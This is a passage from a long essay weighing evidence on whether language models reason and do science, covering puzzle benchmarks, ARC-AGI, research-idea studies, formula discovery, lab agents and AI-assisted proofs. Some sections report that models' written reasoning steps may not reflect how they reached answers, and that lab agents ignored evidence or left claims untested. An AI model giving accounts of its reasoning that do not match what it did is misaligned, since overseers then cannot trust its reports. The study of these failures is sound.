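- **Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, so the models had failed at something impossible.
- **The answers were too long.** A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000, and the limit was 64,000. Some models stopped early and explained that they wanted to keep the answer short.

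Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. The models could produce the method, but they may have remembered it rather than worked it out, because the puzzle is a standard exercise for programmers.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted the first objection and dropped the impossible puzzles. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the objection about length doesn't explain the failures with fewer disks. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves. An attempt to save space would explain why a model stopped early, but not why it put a large disk on a small one. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports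 that no answers were cut off in its Tower of Hanoi tests, which had a limit of 30,000 tokens.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, the model failed consistently from about eight disks. Yet it reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version takes many moves but is easy, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can row back, and this can be repeated until everyone is across. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

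Small slips may explain much of what remains, for the reason janus gave about tasks with many steps. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in only 8%. Shojaee and colleagues answered that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when they removed randomness from its choice of tokens. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so this doesn't rule out slips.

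The surviving finding is that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they were given it. This is a serious weakness in a worker or scientist. It is weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason. There was no human comparison, so we don't know how many people could list 255 moves without a mistake.

The result may also be out of date. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that it came from a quirk in how older models were trained, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. But Bubeck works for OpenAI, which makes those models, and he also said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

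### Puzzles written to be new

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that test-takers should not have seen before. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes almost no outside knowledge.

ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) mentions H-ARC, a large 2024 study in which people attempted all 400 of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and solved about 64% on average. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the designers kept only evaluation puzzles that at least two people had solved.

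*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. The designers regarded anything below 5% as noise. The format was the same and people could still solve the puzzles, so much of what o3 could do on the first version had not carried over. But these scores only show how o3 did at that time. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version.

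High scores on grid puzzles don't prove that a model found the intended rules. Quanta describes work at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did well on similar puzzles by using superficial shortcuts.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games instead, and the player isn't told the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019, intended to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. This is fairly close to the linguist's task, because the player has to find the pattern without being shown it.

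People can complete all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a good human player who is also new to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. The maximum score for a level is 115%. The Foundation averages the level scores within each game, then averages the game scores.

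The squaring makes the scores easy to misread. A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human would score only 25%. The best score at the release, about 0.5%, could have come from finishing very few levels or from finishing many of them with about 14 times as many actions as the human, so it does not mean that the model solved one game in 200.

Scores rose quickly, from about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 to the 62.7% that the Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). If Astra had finished every level equally efficiently, that score would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

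On the same day, the Foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its actions. The 62.7% came from the standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, so it is the score to compare with the earlier ones. The 99.9% came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, meaning the record of the game available to the model. The higher score shows what the model can do with its maker's tools, but it is harder to tell how much of that performance is due to the model itself.

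These results make it implausible that current systems can only recall solutions to problems they have seen. They also count against the prediction that models will fail on any problem nobody has written about, though companies may have trained their models on similar games. As with the Olympiad medals, the results are much weaker evidence about what pretraining alone can do. Games also give immediate, free feedback on every action, unlike laboratory experiments.

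### Do the written steps count as reasoning?

The steps that a reasoning model writes out often look like those of a careful person, but they may not show how the model reached its answer. Quanta describes several experiments on this:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
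- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.
- In another study, between 30% and 60% of the steps that openly available models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

Kambhampati concludes that a model's intermediate steps are like mumbling to jog one's memory. They make the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, regardless of what they mean. He calls this "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. It would explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can reward the right answer regardless of the steps.

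Bubeck disagrees. He told Quanta that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and pointed to the chain of thought the company released after the model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026. But the released version is a rewritten summary, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the original steps produced the solution. His better argument is that discussing what the models can do is more productive than explaining it away.

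The experiments also don't establish Kambhampati's conclusion. If up to 60% of the steps hardly mattered, at least 40% mattered more. Some of the tests used small models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that the results may not hold for the latest ones. Even if the written steps didn't explain how a model reached its answer, the model could still be reasoning in its internal computations. People also solve problems and then give tidy accounts that leave out what really happened.

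Block, whose tape machine gave sensible replies by looking them up, held that whether an answer is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. On that view, we should have evidence about the process before we call a correct answer reasoning. But if general reasoning capacity means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, a model can have it even if its steps are strange, as long as they keep working when the problem changes. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that we want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning.

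How a model reaches an answer still matters where nobody can check the answer. A mathematician can verify a proof without caring how a machine found it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out that outside such fields, we want the right answer for the right reason, because otherwise we don't know when to trust the model's next answer.

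## Can models carry out the steps of a scientific inquiry?

A scientific inquiry can go wrong at any stage and still look right. A proposal may sound promising but fail in the laboratory, or a formula may fit the data for the wrong reason. Researchers have tested models at several stages, from the first idea to the final claim.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 language-technology researchers for one research idea each. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing bias or improving their mathematics. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers couldn't identify the machine-generated ones by their prose.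 In a small trial, experts did no better than chance at telling the human proposals from the machine-generated ones.

Seventy-nine experts scored ideas from a model and from human researchers on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which were which. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. The other differences were smaller, and the model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility. The comparison slightly favored the model, because most of the researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

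In a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first, randomly assigning them 24 of the model's ideas and 19 human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed each idea.

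| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished | Model's ideas: proposal | Model's ideas: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

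Before there were any results, reviewers often judged a proposal on the assumption that it would work. In the first study, their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. One of the model's proposals called for native speakers of several languages to rate its outputs, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The person who carried out the project replaced them with an automatic judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. In all, six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but leaving out those six didn't change the result.

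This is the most direct test here of whether fluency makes scientific work look better than it is, because experts judged the same ideas before and after the experiments. All the proposals had the same style, so elegant prose can't explain the inflated scores. The reviewers were responding to coherent, relevant and plausible plans, which is what fluency means in a research proposal.

The evidence comes from one narrow field and one model from 2024. People also spent less time on the model's ideas than on the human ones (94 hours against 113), though reviewers rated the code quality the same. A later study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), compares the range of models' ideas with the range in published papers. It does not repeat the experiment, so it doesn't show whether newer models' ideas hold up better when carried out.

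### Formulas that fit

Scientists often look for a law, usually a short formula, that describes their measurements. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 118 problems of this kind from six disciplines. Their test, SciLaws-Bench, dates from September 2026 and covers recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

In the first part of the test, a model gets real data, analyses them with Python for up to 30 turns, and submits a formula. The researchers then apply the formula to data that the model has not seen. On problems that use an ordinary measure of error, the score is

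score = 1 − ½ × (error of the model's formula / error of the best published formula)

with a minimum of 0. Matching the best published formula earns 50%, and halving its error earns 75%. GPT-6 had the highest average, 51.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 48.9%. The best models were therefore roughly level with the published formulas at prediction, which is a considerable achievement for 30 turns of work.

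The researchers scored scientific validity separately, using a checklist for each problem drawn from the literature. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Such cases were common enough that fit was a poor guide to validity. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid one 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the difference in fit was large, the figure was only 66.4%.

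In one problem, about how electric charge is spread inside the proton, the measurements covered only part of the range on which the formula would have to work. GPT-5.4-mini tried several kinds of formula. They all missed the measurements by only about 0.012, but at the far end of the range their predictions ran from 0.09 to 1.02. The measurements were not enough to choose between the formulas, so the choice depended on knowing something about protons.

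### Worlds with altered laws

A model may also submit a good formula because it memorized one in training. Huang and colleagues checked this by naming the variables in each problem and asking for the published formula without showing any data. All 14 models supplied the formula for 11 problems, and none did for 46.

The second part of the test uses a simulated world for each problem, governed by an altered version of the original law. For example, one world uses a published formula for how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground, with an added term for the energy lost as the waves travel. A model starts with no data and has to choose which measurements to make. It earns half marks for recovering the published formula and full marks for recovering the whole altered law.

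Familiarity with a formula helped models recover its published form but not an altered version. On average, models recovered the published form in 92% of the problems whose formulas they all remembered and 61% of those whose formulas none remembered. They recovered the complete altered law in 12% to 13% of problems, whether or not the original was familiar. With the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, all 14 models found the textbook formula, but none found the alteration.

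GPT-6 did much better than the average, recovering the complete law in 42% of all problems. It also did so in 39% of the problems whose original formula no model remembered, a result that memory cannot easily explain. The hidden laws were extensions of known ones, though, so GPT-6 was completing an existing scheme rather than inventing a new one.

GPT-5.5 beat the best published formula on real data from the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958, by combining a smooth trend with yearly cycles. It failed in the altered world, where the hidden law was an exponential. GPT-5.5 made seven rounds of measurements and fitted an exponential to them, but then submitted a quadratic, which followed the data well but had the wrong form.

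Choosing the right answer seems to be a separate skill from producing it. Weaker models often tried formulas about as good as those of the leading models but then submitted worse ones. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini choose among five of its own finished answers, 60% of the time it passed over an answer that was at least as good in both fit and validity and better in one of them. The model had no access to the data used for scoring, so it couldn't be expected to choose perfectly. But GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost much less by choosing badly, which suggests that this weakness is shrinking.

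### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A person can predict where a planet will be from the shapes of the orbits alone, but if they know the force, they can also work out the path of a comet or a cannonball.

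In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network on which language models are based, to predict planetary orbits. Its predictions were very accurate. To test what kind of knowledge it had acquired, the researchers then gave it a small amount of information about forces and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, the forces it produced should have obeyed the formula above, but the formula that best described its answers made no physical sense.

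This is a counterexample to one version of the training claim, Sutskever's argument that accurate prediction requires a model of the world behind the data. The network predicted accurately with something more like the old astronomers' epicycles. The missing law also mattered in practice, since models that did better on this kind of test also did better when the researchers adapted them to new tasks that depended on the law.

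The network was only about the size of GPT-2, however, and it had been trained on orbits rather than physics textbooks. A current language model can state Newton's law because people have written it down, so the experiment is better evidence of what a network learns from prediction alone than of what a current language model can do. One failure also doesn't show that every network would fail. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, focuses on why the network failed.

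### Do agents use their evidence?

Chemistry students learn to identify the metals dissolved in an unknown liquid by adding reagents, watching for colours and solids, and ruling out candidates. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this exercise in a simulated laboratory with a limited amount of liquid. Tasks in seven other areas included working out the structure of a molecule and operating a real atomic force microscope. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, and the study covered more than 25,000 runs.

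The agents were good at following a set procedure, such as running a standard simulation with guidance, but worse at forming and testing hypotheses. On the hardest versions of the liquid and molecule tasks, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60%.

To see how the agents worked, the researchers labelled the steps in a sample of runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested. It revised its position because of contradictory evidence in only 26%, and it used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%.

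The 68% counts any run in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so it can be high even if agents ignore evidence only occasionally. An agent with a 10% chance of overlooking each result would overlook at least one in 65% of runs with ten results. The overall figures also include routine procedures in which there may be no hypothesis to revise. Agents still did poorly on tasks that called for hypotheses, which are more informative, ignoring evidence in 60% of those runs and leaving a claim untested in 63%.

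Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled the runs. It agreed with human labellers 95.7% of the time on the 25 runs they also labelled, so using it as the labeller is probably not a serious problem. A harder problem is that the labels depend on what the agent wrote down. If a model's written steps don't reliably show how it reached its answer, it may have taken account of a result without mentioning it. But the low scores on the difficult tasks suggest that poor record-keeping was not the only problem.

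Ríos-García and colleagues think the problem lies in the models, not in the software around them. Changing that software made little difference. Giving an agent the opening steps of a successful run helped only with routine procedures. On tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that developers will have to train models to reason well, not just to get the right answer.

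*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gives some reason to think the software matters more than this. An agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. Under a protocol that tied each change of belief to a piece of evidence, the agent completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to updated belief, and its verdicts often differed from its first guesses. A record of updates makes the agent's reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee better conclusions.

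None of the three models in the chemistry study is among the strongest today. Science News reported that nobody had yet run the same test on agents based on reasoning models, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Reading a laboratory result

Much scientific evidence comes as pictures, such as spectra, microscope images or the dark bands on a gel. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,116 questions about such evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science. Working scientists and doctoral students wrote them from published papers and their own experiments. The team removed or revised any question that a reader could answer without the picture.

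The test first appeared in August 2026, and the researchers later added newer models. Of the 28 models in the revised version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7%. Four models specialised for science averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for the general ones, so more exposure to scientific material did not guarantee a higher score. When the researchers let eleven models search the web, and all but one of those run code, the best score rose only to 56.1%.

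Han and colleagues interpret the low scores as a failure to draw conclusions that stay within the evidence. That is plausible, but a model that reasons well will still get the answer wrong if it misreads a spectrum. The scoring can't distinguish misreading from poor reasoning because it compares only the final answer with the correct one. It also counts refusals as errors, which lowered Claude models' scores on some questions about viruses. How far 54.9% falls short of a scientist's ability depends on how well scientists outside the team would do on the same questions.

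### From data to claims

The same data can support different kinds of claim. An average describes the sample, but saying that a fertiliser made plants grow requires assumptions about what else might have made them grow. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, tested 15 models on six kinds of claim in July 2026. Their main results come from artificial datasets, which they generated from known relationships. Each question had an open and a multiple-choice version.

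GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score on the open questions, 58.3%. Its results varied greatly with the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | What the model has to do | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Summarise the measurements | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Inferential | Judge a wider claim from a sample | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Exploratory | Find patterns worth testing | 53.8% | 45.5% |
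| Causal | Estimate the effect of an intervention | 52.8% | 40.8% |
| Mechanistic | Explain the process behind the data | 47.0% | 83.0% |
| Predictive | Estimate unknown or future values | 34.5% | 58.3% |

For the question of fluency, the most interesting gap is on mechanisms, where GPT-5.4 picked the right explanation from a list 83% of the time but produced it unaided only 47% of the time. A multiple-choice test alone would have made it look nearly as good at explaining data as at describing them. On exploratory and causal claims, the model did worse with the list than without it, perhaps because a wrong option looked attractive.

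Stronger models were better at working out what a question was about and which variables mattered. Their remaining mistakes were mostly in choosing an analysis, relating the variables to each other and drawing the conclusion.

A high score on this test would not prove much about a model's scientific ability, though. Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on other questions from the same collection. Its score on open questions rose from 5.0% to 53.1%, higher than that of any open-source model tested without this training. It had probably learned how this kind of question works, rather than become a better scientist than models many times its size. The 15 models tested also predate GPT-6, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems would do now.

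### Discoveries and facts seen only once

Somebody already knows the answers to all these tests. Discoveries and fabrications both have to go beyond the training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues argued in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026) that discovery and fabrication have a common source.

A statistical method can estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 200/1,000, or 20%. If many species have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all.

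The same reasoning applies to facts in training data. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2024 that if 20% of the statements in the data occur only once, a well-calibrated model should make false statements at least about 20% of the time. A model is well calibrated, roughly, if its probabilities match how often things are true. Their result concerns facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as the year a novel came out.

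Science is less arbitrary than that. Known compounds make some untried compounds much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the plausible but unseen statements the frontier, and assume that each has a probability of being true somewhere between α and β. If M is the share of facts seen only once and D is the expected share of the model's output that consists of discoveries, then for a perfectly calibrated model and a very large dataset

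α × (1 − ρ) × M ≤ D ≤ β × M

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier and are almost certainly false. Take M = 20%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 50%. Discoveries should then make up between 1% and 10% of what the model produces. Raising M raises both limits, so a dataset with more facts that occur only once gives a model more room for discovery as well as for error.

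The researchers tested this by training models from two openly available families on datasets in which they controlled M. One task was to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and the other was to propose changes to DNA that would alter gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training on more facts that occurred only once consistently led to more matches. This effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated, as the theory predicts, and greater variety in the data could not explain the effect.

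This is good evidence that a model can extrapolate to truths it has not read. But the experiments test whether a model can find new members of a known category, such as another compound with the desired property. They don't test whether it can invent the category, which is what Yudkowsky meant by deep cognition.

Models also produce false proposals along with correct ones. If each proposal at the frontier of a field has a 10% chance of being true, a model will produce about nine false proposals for every true one, and it can describe all ten equally fluently. Chemists have no proof checker to sort them, so they may have to make and test each compound.

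## What have models contributed to mathematics and science?

Mathematicians have proof checkers, and most of the famous open problems that language models have helped solve are mathematical. Solving an open problem is better evidence of reasoning than a test score, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. But an announcement may leave out how much people did, how often the model failed, and whether anyone else has checked the result.

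### Test problems and open problems

FrontierMath is a mathematics test from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The problems are at research level, but each has a known answer that a program can check. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this set in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but most of the rise reflects better models, because a perfect solver would have scored 50% on the original version even if errors had made half its problems impossible.

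Epoch also has a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A run with a fixed budget solved 2 of them, or about 3%, and a larger budget might have solved more. Open problems tend to be harder than test problems because mathematicians have already solved the easier ones. With a fixed set, we can count the failures as well as the successes. An OpenAI model also found what Smithsonian Magazine calls a clever solution to an Erdős problem from 1946, but we can't tell from one success how many other problems the model tried.

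### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. It published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers. If each group solved one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. But this isn't a true success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and some of the published results may be wrong.

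The manuscripts claim to settle some well-known questions, including one about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI had translated some of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but acknowledged that the others might contain errors. A group of mathematicians the company had consulted did not endorse the results.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the total. The true share with errors could be much higher, because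 mathematicians need a long time to read hundreds of papers.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether these equations always have well-behaved solutions. The equations would break down if they predicted that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, since no real fluid can do that.

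OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had found such a breakdown. In their solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster without limit. The prize rules allow an external force, although a solution without one would be a stronger result.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers guided the work. They chose the prize problems after hearing a rumour that two had been solved, and they asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to that problem. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect each group's best ideas and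 pass them to the others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They took 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. By this account, the agents supplied the mathematics, and people decided where to direct the effort and which results to share.

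Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also been close to a solution after working on the problem for almost a year with Claude and Codex. They had found a breakdown for fluids without viscosity when an external force acts on them. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their Codex sessions. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that he got no answer.

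OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. There is no public evidence that it happened. But mathematicians now type their unfinished solutions into chatbots, so the possibility weakens the usual argument that a model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem.

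The Lean code compiled as expected, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct. But several mathematicians found the 166-page written version virtually unreadable. The models' proof of Buckmaster and Alpöge's result also passed the Lean check, but Buckmaster told Scientific American that the models' English explanation was barely readable. In both cases the reasoning was sound but the writing was poor, so good writing does not explain why the proofs were accepted. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that a model's fluent prose will hide bad reasoning.

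On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper making the still unverified claim that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an external force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

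### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in this estimate to the points where a function, now called the Riemann zeta function, equals zero. He proposed that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the line where the first coordinate (the "real part") is 1/2. If he was right, the errors in the estimate are as small as they can be.

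One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed the weaker result that no zero has a real part above 7/8. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through this proof by 19 October, but had not done so for other recent AI proofs.

A month later, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The kernel starts from basic axioms and checks that no step in the argument has a gap, whether the code came from a careful mathematician or an unreliable model.

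Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody also has to confirm that this is the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, reports the following checks:

- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as it appears in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted the statement.
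- Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. There is now very little reason to doubt the proof.

It remains unclear how much of the proof is Claude's. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He was not yet an expert in these parts and warned that his summary of them might make no sense. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". In August,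 Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. The later success could be due to a better model, a longer search, Alpöge's choice of approach, or all three.

It is also unclear whether the proof contains the kind of new concept that Yudkowsky associated with deep cognition. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof almost certainly requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), early reviewers say that a core idea is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures, a related group of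 problems solved in the twentieth century, to the whole numbers. The general idea was not new, since mathematicians had long hoped to do something like this, but nobody had made it work.

Alpöge has said that the code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one. As of early December, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account. Until one appears, it will be hard to tell whether Claude invented something or combined known methods at enormous length.

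A human may have solved the problem too. On the day of Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, considers the proof credible and without major gaps, but mathematicians are still checking it.

### How much can hard work achieve?

Another prize problem, the Clay Institute's problem on Yang–Mills theory, gives a clearer idea of what models can do with an existing plan. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory is consistent without any simplifying approximations and that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap.

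OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had solved the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by the company said on 10 November that they were satisfied, having checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the actual problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

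The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped formulate the prize problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. This closely resembles a possibility Yudkowsky couldn't rule out in 2021, that a machine could do science through a huge number of shallow thoughts. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is a long way off. If a model soon solves the mass gap anyway, it will be much harder to argue that these systems only complete work that people have started.

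### Enzymes, drugs and bacteria

In laboratory science, models have mostly contributed hypotheses, while people have done the experiments. Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, uses several agents based on Gemini models. A scientist sets a goal, some agents generate hypotheses, and others criticise them, compare them in a tournament and improve the best ones.

In one test, the system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose some of the drugs to try, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. However, many drugs that work on cells in a dish don't help patients.

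Another test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how some of these pieces get into so many different species. The pieces pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them infect different bacteria. Penadés asked the AI co-scientist the same question, and its top hypothesis was correct.

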